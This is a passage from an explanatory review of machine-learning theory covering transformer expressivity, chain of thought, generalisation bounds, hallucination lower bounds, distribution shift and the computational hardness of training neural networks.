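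| Inputs $D$ | Cubes that suffice for an error of 0.1 | Bits of weights needed to cover all such targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Real image classifiers can work well with thousands of inputs or more because they don't have to represent every Lipschitz function. The function that separates chanterelles from death caps, for example, is far more regular than an arbitrary pattern of peaks and dips.

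### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some functions are hard to represent because they need many steps in sequence. A transformer has the same number of layers whether the input is ten tokens long or a million. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the consequences of this fixed depth by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length $n$. The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

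A transformer of fixed depth that stores each number in a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC⁰. Deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s is outside AC⁰, so no such transformer can do it for strings of every length. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The obstacle is counting, because a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, too few to record every possible count of 1s in a string of a million bits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the restriction to AC⁰ remains even if the number of entries in each vector grows polynomially with the length of the input.

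Theorists therefore usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of $n$, which means about 20 bits for a million tokens. The transformer can then count, but it stays within TC⁰. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups $n$ times. Finding the ball is a version of the word problem, which is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer of this kind can find the ball for every $n$. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals PTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

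Conjectures of this sort can turn out to be false. Many hardness results assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which sets a minimum on the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Those results have therefore lost their basis. Neither the refutation nor the November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, settles whether TC⁰ equals PTIME. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

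Some limits on looking things up need no conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mother and the landlord of each of $n$ people, all of them on the same list, and asks for the landlord of Anna's mother. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot always answer correctly if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log n$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits per entry. The proof treats the two tables and the question as three people, with messages going only to the person who holds the question. The holder of the landlord table doesn't know who Anna's mother is, so the message has to convey the entire table, which contains $n \log n$ bits. With 12 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16 bits per entry, the left side is 12,480, and the limit applies from about 1,220 people. The paper also bounds the error rate when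 the tables are random. For 10,000 people, this layer would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit for decoders with several layers. Decoders are the transformers used in chatbots, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The task is a chain of $L$ lookups, and the table needed last comes first in the prompt. A decoder with $L$ layers fails whenever $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, while $L+1$ layers suffice with vectors whose size hardly grows with $n$. Having one layer too few can therefore require an enormous increase in width, at least for very long prompts. The bound does not apply at practical sizes. For two layers with the same heads, vectors and precision as before, it would apply only to prompts of more than $10^{1000}$ tokens.

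### Writing out intermediate steps

A chatbot can produce text before its answer, called a chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of sequential steps is no longer fixed by the number of layers. In the cups example, the model could write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass would have to handle only one swap. Chen and colleagues show that even a single layer can do their chained lookups if it writes out $L$ steps, so this advantage of chain of thought does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

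Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much each amount of writing adds. The details of the attention mechanism vary, but all the rows here except the last assume that precision grows with $\log n$:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | All linear-time problems, and none that need more than quadratic time |
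| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

A constant number of written tokens adds nothing beyond TC⁰ either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains that a circuit can try all possible short texts in parallel, so the steps need not happen in sequence. For the polynomial case, the proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. The transformer adds up all past movements to get the machine's current position, then finds the last visit to that position and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

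If a model writes enough intermediate steps, each pass can be very simple. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), polynomially many steps allow even one artificial neuron to compute everything in P/poly, a class that includes PTIME. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does not assume that precision grows, but its transformers need more layers for longer computations. Models can also add sequential steps without writing, by running the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with chain of thought.

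Some tasks remain out of reach even with polynomially many written steps. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved, without relying on any open conjecture, that perfect play in chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board takes time exponential in $n$. On the ordinary board, a large enough network could in principle store the best move for every position, but there are more than $10^{44}$ positions.

### Whether one minimiser is enough

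A hypothesis class has no approximation error if it contains at least one minimiser, however many other functions it lacks. The squaring unit and the two constant rules for the biased coin are examples. Maier and colleagues attribute the approximation error to a network's class being smaller than the set of all functions, but a smaller class can still contain a minimiser. It does for a narrow task with a simple target, and the OSA can then fail only through limited data or imperfect optimisation.

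Exact next-token probabilities for all human text require storage and computation that a model of fixed size may not have. A model with a billion 16-bit weights can hold 16 billion bits. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so if the text includes the numbers of a billion people, the weights can store fewer than half of them. The model's computation is also limited. For example, a web page may print a long program followed by its output, and the pretraining loss measures the model's prediction of that output after a single pass, without letting the model write out steps first.

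A model of fixed size whose weights have finite precision can represent only a finite number of functions, and almost certainly none of them exactly matches every probability in human language. The resulting approximation error could still be very small. The theorems don't determine its size, which researchers estimate by fitting a term for model size to measured losses.

For a model meant to take useful actions of every kind, the standard is even higher, because the OSA compares it with all functions, including those that no computer could evaluate in a reasonable time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The Bayes optimum would output such a group whenever one exists. If P ≠ NP, which Fortnow believes but does not expect anyone to prove soon, no algorithm solves this kind of problem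 efficiently in every case. Fortnow adds that neural networks could still work well on the cases people care about, so the average loss from this source might be small. If the model were compared only with functions that its own network can represent, the approximation error would be zero by definition, but a model that met this standard could still be far from satisfying the OSA.

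## Finite data: what a sample leaves undetermined

Even if a network can represent a minimiser of the population objective, the training algorithm sees only a sample, and other functions may fit that sample equally well. Maier and colleagues think this matters more than limited capacity or imperfect optimisation. A finite sample replaces the population objective with a different, empirical one, whereas the other two problems make the right solution harder to reach. The harm depends on how many functions the algorithm chooses between and how regular the true function is.

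### Uniform convergence

Choosing a function by its training loss is safe if the training loss of every function in the class is close to its population loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call a sample ε-representative if the two losses differ by at most ε for every function. The function with the lowest training loss then has a population loss at most 2ε above the best in the class, since its training loss may be up to ε too low and the best function's training loss up to ε too high. A class has the uniform convergence property if large enough samples are very likely to be ε-representative, whatever the distribution.

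The simplest proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For one function chosen in advance, with losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, the probability that the two losses differ by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a class of $|\mathcal{H}|$ functions, the probability that any of them differs by more than ε is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times as large. Setting this equal to a small δ gives

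$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the mushroom company used a rule with 20 weights of 16 bits each, which can represent at most $2^{320}$ functions. With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.047. For a network with a million such weights, ε is 10.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.1 for this network would take about 550 million photographs.

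The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better measure of a class than the number of functions in it. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have a VC dimension of 4. The dimension often equals the number of parameters, but functions based on $\sin(\theta x)$ have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. Under the zero–one loss, the number of examples needed to guarantee an accuracy of ε for every distribution is within constant factors of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. If some function in the class makes no mistakes, the estimation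 error shrinks faster, roughly as $d/n$.

### No free lunch

Every learning algorithm needs some restriction of this kind or other prior knowledge. Suppose 100 photographs are equally likely to be drawn, and coin flips decide their labels. An algorithm is given 50 random draws with their correct labels. Because some photographs are drawn more than once, about 60 are missing from the sample on average. The algorithm has no information about their labels, so it gets half of them wrong on average, for an error rate of about 30 per cent across all 100. This is an average over all $2^{100}$ possible labellings, so at least one labelling must give an error rate at least that high.

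Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the simpler fact that at least half the photographs are always missing, which gives an average error rate of at least 1/4. If the error rate is at least 1/8 with probability $p$, its average is at most $p + (1-p)/8$, so $p$ must be at least 1/7. This proves their no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning algorithm that sorts inputs into two classes, and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no mistakes but the algorithm has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) turned the textbook's argument into a proof that a computer can check, in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

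The theorem shows that no algorithm satisfies the OSA on every task. It does not show that an algorithm must fail on any particular task, since for each labelling some algorithm simply outputs it. Real mushrooms are not poisonous or edible at random, so an algorithm that favours regular functions may need far fewer photographs than it would in the worst case.

### Why large networks generalise anyway

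In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed how little the uniform bounds explain about neural networks. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Even without regularisation, it fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones and kept the same training settings, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. The class contains functions whose training and population error rates differ by about 0.9, so no useful bound on that difference can hold for all of them.

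Uniform bounds can fail even when they cover only the functions that training is likely to return. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which gradient descent reaches a low population error, but the best possible uniform bound over its likely outputs is still close to 1.

A perfect fit to noisy data can be nearly harmless. Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression and called it benign overfitting (2020). For example, suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and the model also receives 10,000 irrelevant inputs, each with variance 0.0001, compared with 1 for $x_1$. Many settings of the 10,001 weights fit 100 training examples exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution uses $x_1$ to fit the signal and the irrelevant inputs to fit the noise, since each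 training example has its own nearly unique combination of them. On a new example, the contributions of the irrelevant inputs almost cancel. The excess loss is about 0.02, half from misjudging the weight on $x_1$ and half from the memorised noise. With only 100 irrelevant inputs, the exact fit would do far worse on new examples.

Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that real networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly typically show "tempered" overfitting, in which some of the harm from fitting the noise remains however much data they get. The OSA then fails even in the limit of infinite data, unless the developer stops training early or regularises.

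A current account of why networks generalise, which Andrew Gordon Wilson defended in 2025, is that they can represent almost anything but strongly prefer functions with short descriptions. A bound can reflect this preference by allowing a larger gap for functions that take more bits to describe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(h) \le \tilde{\mathcal{L}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{b(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

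where $b(h)$ is the length of its description in bits, in a code chosen before seeing the data. If the network trained on the real labels compresses to 10,000 bits, the last term is 0.26 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them cannot normally be compressed further than that, and the last term is then above 1. The bound thus separates the two cases that looked the same to uniform convergence. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) used compression to obtain informative bounds for language models too. These results don't explain why gradient descent finds compressible functions in the first place.

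### Birthdays and the is-it-valid test

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, do resemble the coin flips of the no-free-lunch theorem, because nobody can work them out from general principles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used such facts to prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained language model produces plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. Their bound assumes that the training data contain no false statements.

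The proof compares generating statements with judging them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones, and let $\hat p(x)$ be the probability that the model generates $x$. Its generative error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal{E}$. Now set up a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked uniformly at random. The model becomes a classifier if one counts a statement as accepted whenever $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on this "Is-It-Valid" test, then

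$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training distribution above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The classifier can err by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting valid statements. Each falsehood it accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice that share. If the valid statements it rejects make up a share $r$ of the training distribution, they contribute $r/2$ to the test error. By the definition of δ, statements below the threshold make up at least $r - \delta$ of the model's output. Valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest are false.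 Adding the bounds for the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because it equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold together. If the slope were not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

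### Facts that appear once

To get a numerical bound from the inequality, Kalai and colleagues suppose that each person's birthday is an independent random choice among the possible dates. A training example names a person and gives either the right date or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples.

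The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about someone whose birthday is not in the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one training example is removed at random, the remaining data lack that person's birthday if and only if the person is a singleton. The model may well have learned the singletons' own birthdays, but its mistakes come from people whose birthdays are missing from the training data.

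The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, any algorithm's output satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $w$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), which is 364 for birthdays. A matching result gives an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the two results give:

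| Training examples | Finite-sample term | Lower bound for any algorithm | Upper bound for the efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

The paper's short version is that a model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once. This is therefore a good approximation only for very large data sets. It is also easy to misread, because the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 1,000 training examples include 200 people once each and 100 others eight times each, two thirds of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20 per cent.

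The same setting can be used to prove directly that the OSA fails. A minimiser of the population objective would assign probability 1 to each person's correct birthday. For a person missing from the data, no algorithm can do better on average than to spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, which gives a log loss of $\ln 365$, or about 5.9. If every example gives a date and a fifth of future questions concern people missing from the data, the average excess loss is at least about 1.2, regardless of network size or training time.

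### Abstaining, remembering and guessing

A model can avoid the bound on falsehoods, unlike the bound on excess loss, by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. They describe a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. Abstaining can reduce falsehoods while raising the pretraining loss. If the training text nearly always gives a date, a model that abstains on unfamiliar people has a higher loss than one that guesses.

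Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 4,326 factual questions. They had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, but accuracy also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent, so the more reliable system would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard. The objective is misspecified, and satisfying it better would make the problem worse.

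A second objection concerns which facts the bound covers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the 2023 paper by Kalai and Vempala that first proved a bound of this type, distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from rules, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the distinction. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum, so a sum that appears once in the data is no evidence of future errors. Conversely, models have often invented book and article references even though most publications appear many times in the training data, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the network is a poor way to store such facts.

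*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) attributes hallucination to the limited memory a model has for recognising known facts. It assumes perfect training on perfect data and counts every statement outside the known facts as false, so missing data cannot be the cause. If true statements are very rare among plausible ones, accepting every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of the falsehoods takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact, or 6.6 bits for a share of 1 per cent and 19.9 bits for one in a million. With too little memory, a model minimises log loss by being confident about all the facts and equally confident about some falsehoods. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs). In the excess-loss decomposition, these falsehoods come from approximation error,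 so more data would not help. It would help with the falsehoods that Kalai and colleagues describe, which come from estimation error.

Even that depends on what the extra data contain. Kalai and Vempala's basic bound includes a correction term that grows with the size of the corpus, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) removed the dependence on corpus size without the additional assumption that Kalai and Vempala had needed. They showed that hallucination depends instead on "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. Under their assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, and one that never innovates cannot. But they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the data. This is reasonable for birthdays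 but wrong for arithmetic, so the result does not show that models cannot say anything new and true.

Experiments support the basic relationship where its assumptions hold. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and varied the share of facts that appeared once. The hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to that share. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the corpus, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract worst case, in which a learner sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new ones. For some collections of possible sets, an adversary can choose the set and the order of the examples so that a given algorithm never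 produces a valid string. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result limits what one can guarantee for every problem and implies little about ordinary text.

### Training data from elsewhere

All the bounds so far assume that the training examples come from the population the model will be used on. Maier and colleagues note that real data sets are often biased and their examples are often not independent. They give the example of a classifier that recognises insects in natural photographs but fails on unusual backgrounds because it has learned to associate insects with foliage. More photographs of insects on leaves would not correct this error.

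In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounded the harm for classifiers under the zero–one loss. Write $S$ for the source distribution, where the training data come from, and $T$ for the target distribution, where the model will work. For every classifier $h$ in the class,

$$\mathcal{L}_T(h) \le \mathcal{L}_S(h) + \Delta(S,T) + \eta$$

Suppose the mushroom company trained its app on photographs of mushrooms growing in forests, and its customers photograph picked mushrooms on kitchen tables. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_S(h)$, is the app's error rate on forest photographs, say 2 per cent. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on forest photographs and at some rate on kitchen photographs. The second term, $\Delta(S,T)$, is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair, say 10 percentage points. The third term, $\eta$, is the lowest sum of the two error rates,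 forest and kitchen, that any single classifier in the class achieves. If the classifier with the lowest sum errs on 0.4 per cent of forest photographs and 0.6 per cent of kitchen ones, $\eta$ is 1 per cent. The app's error rate on kitchen photographs is then at most $2 + 10 + 1 = 13$ per cent.

The bound follows from comparing $h$ with the classifier that achieves $\eta$. In kitchens, $h$ can be wrong only where that classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in kitchens is at most $\Delta$ higher than in forests, and their disagreement rate in forests is at most the sum of their error rates there.

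More forest photographs can lower the first term but not the other two. The company can estimate $\Delta$ from unlabeled kitchen photographs, but estimating $\eta$ requires labels from both places. For a large network, $\Delta$ may be close to 1, because a class rich enough to tell kitchens from forests contains pairs of classifiers that disagree only in kitchens. The bound then gives no useful limit on the error, even if the app works well in both places.

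A shift doesn't always change the right answer. If only the frequencies of inputs change, $y = x^2$ remains a minimiser for the parabola example. But the best function in a restricted class, such as straight lines, can change. With unlimited data from between −1 and 1, the best straight line is $y = 1/3$. If the inputs then come only from between 0 and 1, that line has a loss of 0.089, while $y = x - 1/6$ would have a loss of 0.006. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when mycologists discover that a species they considered edible is poisonous, even the old Bayes optimum is wrong.

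### When the model moves the target

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called this setting performative prediction and let the population distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depend on the weights of the deployed model. For example, a navigation app might forecast how many minutes a road will take. If it forecasts a long journey, drivers avoid the road and the journey gets shorter. If the actual time averages $60 - 0.5\theta$ minutes when the forecast is $\theta$, a forecast of 30 leads to journeys that average 45 minutes. If the company retrains on those journeys, the app forecasts 45, and the average time falls to 37.5. Continued retraining settles at 40, where the forecast is right on average.

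Retraining converges here because each minute added to the forecast changes the outcome by less than a minute. If the time were $100 - 1.5\theta$, a forecast of 40 would still be correct, but retraining from 30 would produce 55, then 17.5, then 73.75, with ever larger swings. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the distribution's sensitivity to the weights is less than $\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ measures the loss's curvature and $\beta$ measures how strongly its gradient depends on the data. They assumed that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks.

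A model at such a resting point is performatively stable: it has the lowest loss of any model on the distribution it brings about. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the distribution that model would bring about. The two can differ. If longer forecasts also made journey times less variable, the company could lower its average squared error by exaggerating the forecast slightly. The OSA, as Maier and colleagues define it, corresponds to stability if we treat the distribution after deployment as the fixed one. They consider research on performativity too preliminary to build on, but expect the effect to grow as AI systems gain influence.

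### What a fresh sample can certify

A developer can often learn how well a model performs without settling whether it is a minimiser. The company finishes training, fixes the app, and then collects new photographs from the population it cares about, with labels from mycologists. Since the company chose the app before collecting them, Hoeffding's inequality applies to this one function, and the size of the network no longer matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the result for $m$ held-out examples and losses between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the new sample differs from the population loss by at most

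$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 10,000 independent examples and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.014. If the app gets 300 of them wrong, its population error rate is between 1.6 and 4.4 per cent. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes narrows the range to about 2.7 to 3.4 per cent. The certificate concerns the loss rather than the excess loss, so it would be the same whether the errors were all unavoidable, as with the small brown mushrooms, or a better network could have avoided every one.

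This guarantee holds only if the sample played no part in choosing the model. If the company tests 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 photographs and releases the best, a margin of 0.023 covers all of them. The loss must also have an upper limit. Cross-entropy loss has none, so developers of a language model would have to certify something else, such as the share of wrong answers.

Ruling out rare errors requires much larger samples. If the app makes no mistakes on 10,000 photographs, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million photographs without a mistake. The guarantee also covers only the distribution the sample came from. If the company certifies the app on this autumn's photographs and customers then start to trust it with mushrooms they would once have left alone,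 the company needs a new sample.

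## Imperfect optimisation: what training fails to find

A developer with a large enough network and enough data still has to find good weights. Training starts from random weights and may end far from the best ones. Maier and colleagues attribute the resulting optimisation error to limited computing power and deliberate early stopping. Limited computing power usually makes a model worse, but early stopping often improves it.

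### Training as a seating problem

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that perfect training can be intractable even for a tiny network. Their network has $n$ inputs that are 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but an efficient method for solving every case would also give efficient methods for all other problems with easily checked solutions.

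The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into training data. Suppose a host wants to seat $n$ guests at two tables so that no family sits entirely at one table. The network has one input per guest. The empty room and each family are positive examples, and each guest alone is a negative example. Each of the two hidden units draws a flat boundary through the input space. Suppose the output is positive only on the empty room's side of both boundaries. Then at least one boundary must separate each lone guest from the empty room, and the host can assign guests to tables by which boundary separates them. If one boundary cut off every member of a family, each member's weight would be below the threshold, and so would their sum. That boundary would then also cut off the family's example, which must be positive. Weights that fit every example therefore give a valid seating plan, and a similar construction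 turns any valid plan into such weights. Six more examples, using three extra inputs, prevent the output unit from solving the task in another way.

Later results cover ReLUs, which are in use today. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that finding the lowest squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. If one ReLU can fit the data perfectly, linear programming finds the fit quickly, but with two or more ReLUs, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one exists.

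*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that training a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Some training sets of whole numbers can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights, which cannot be written in finitely many binary digits. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) therefore limits the number of bits in the weights. Training ReLU networks is then NP-complete. Training deep networks with polynomial activations, such as squaring, is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, though the proof uses an unusual loss function.

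### From the worst case to ordinary data

If P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every data set. They don't show that any particular data set is hard, and photographs of mushrooms don't encode the seating puzzles used in the proofs. The difficulty also depends on the network. Blum and Rivest describe a variant of their network that is NP-complete to train. A single threshold unit can fit the same data if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights efficiently. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a perfect fit always exists when there are more hidden units than training examples and no two examples contradict each other.

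Gradient descent struggles to learn parity functions, even though a small network can compute any of them exactly. Suppose each input is 30 bits, and the label is 1 if an unknown subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are about a billion possible subsets. The parity functions for any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient contains almost no information about which subset is correct. Solving linear equations, by contrast, finds the subset from little more than 30 examples.

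Such a failure can occur when training stalls at a saddle point, where the loss is flat although some direction leads down. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found this obstacle in tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can also represent parity. At a local minimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, but a better setting may exist elsewhere. They proved that whenever such a network can represent the target, every local minimum that satisfies a minimum-norm condition is a global minimum. Near a half-learned parity solution with $n$ inputs, however, the loss falls no faster than the distance raised to the power $n/2$. For 30 inputs, moving the weights by 0.1 lowers the loss by at most about $10^{-15}$, up to a constant factor. Furman and colleagues infer that practical tasks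 must have some property that parity lacks, since gradient descent handles them well.

### Convergence in wide networks

A set of proofs from 2018 shows that gradient descent does reach a global minimum of the training loss if the network is wide enough. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, considered one hidden layer of ReLUs with squared loss. Let $y$ be the vector of correct answers for the $n$ training examples and $u$ the vector of the network's predictions. With very small steps, the predictions change according to

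$$\frac{du}{dt} = H(t)\,(y-u)$$

where the entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much a correction on example $j$ changes the prediction on example $i$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above a positive number, every pattern of errors shrinks exponentially. Two identical inputs with different labels would make that eigenvalue zero, since no step could correct both predictions, so the proof assumes that no two inputs are parallel.

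A large width keeps $H$ close to its initial value. When many units share each correction, each unit's weights barely move from their random starting values, so few ReLUs switch on or off for any training example. The proof requires a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ for an infinitely wide network and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For the mushroom company's 50,000 photographs, $n^6$ alone is about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep networks and to stochastic gradient descent. The width they require is polynomial in the number of examples and layers, and they acknowledge that it may be too large for practice.

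A network whose weights barely move during training behaves like a linear model with fixed features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) reports that networks trained this way perform worse than usual and no better than some classical linear methods. The proofs that training can in principle reach zero loss describe this kind of training, which seems to leave out much of what makes real networks work. They also hold for arbitrary labels, including random ones, so they imply nothing about the population loss.

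### The choice among many minima

Once a network can fit its data perfectly, many settings of the weights have zero or near-zero training loss, and the training algorithm determines which of these the network approaches. Theorists call the algorithm's tendency to favour some settings over others its implicit bias. For wide networks with one hidden layer, *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that gradient descent converges to a certain minimum-norm solution, even though the objective does not penalise the norm.

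The best-understood case is logistic regression on separable data, where a flat boundary can divide the two classes without error. If the weights $w$ classify every training example correctly, then $2w$ has a lower log loss, because it gives every correct label a higher probability. Scaling up the weights brings the loss closer to zero, but no finite weights reach zero, so the empirical minimiser that the excess-loss decomposition relies on doesn't exist. The weights keep growing as training continues, and only their direction affects the classification.

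Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction. After $t$ steps, for almost every separable data set,

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \text{a bounded remainder}$$

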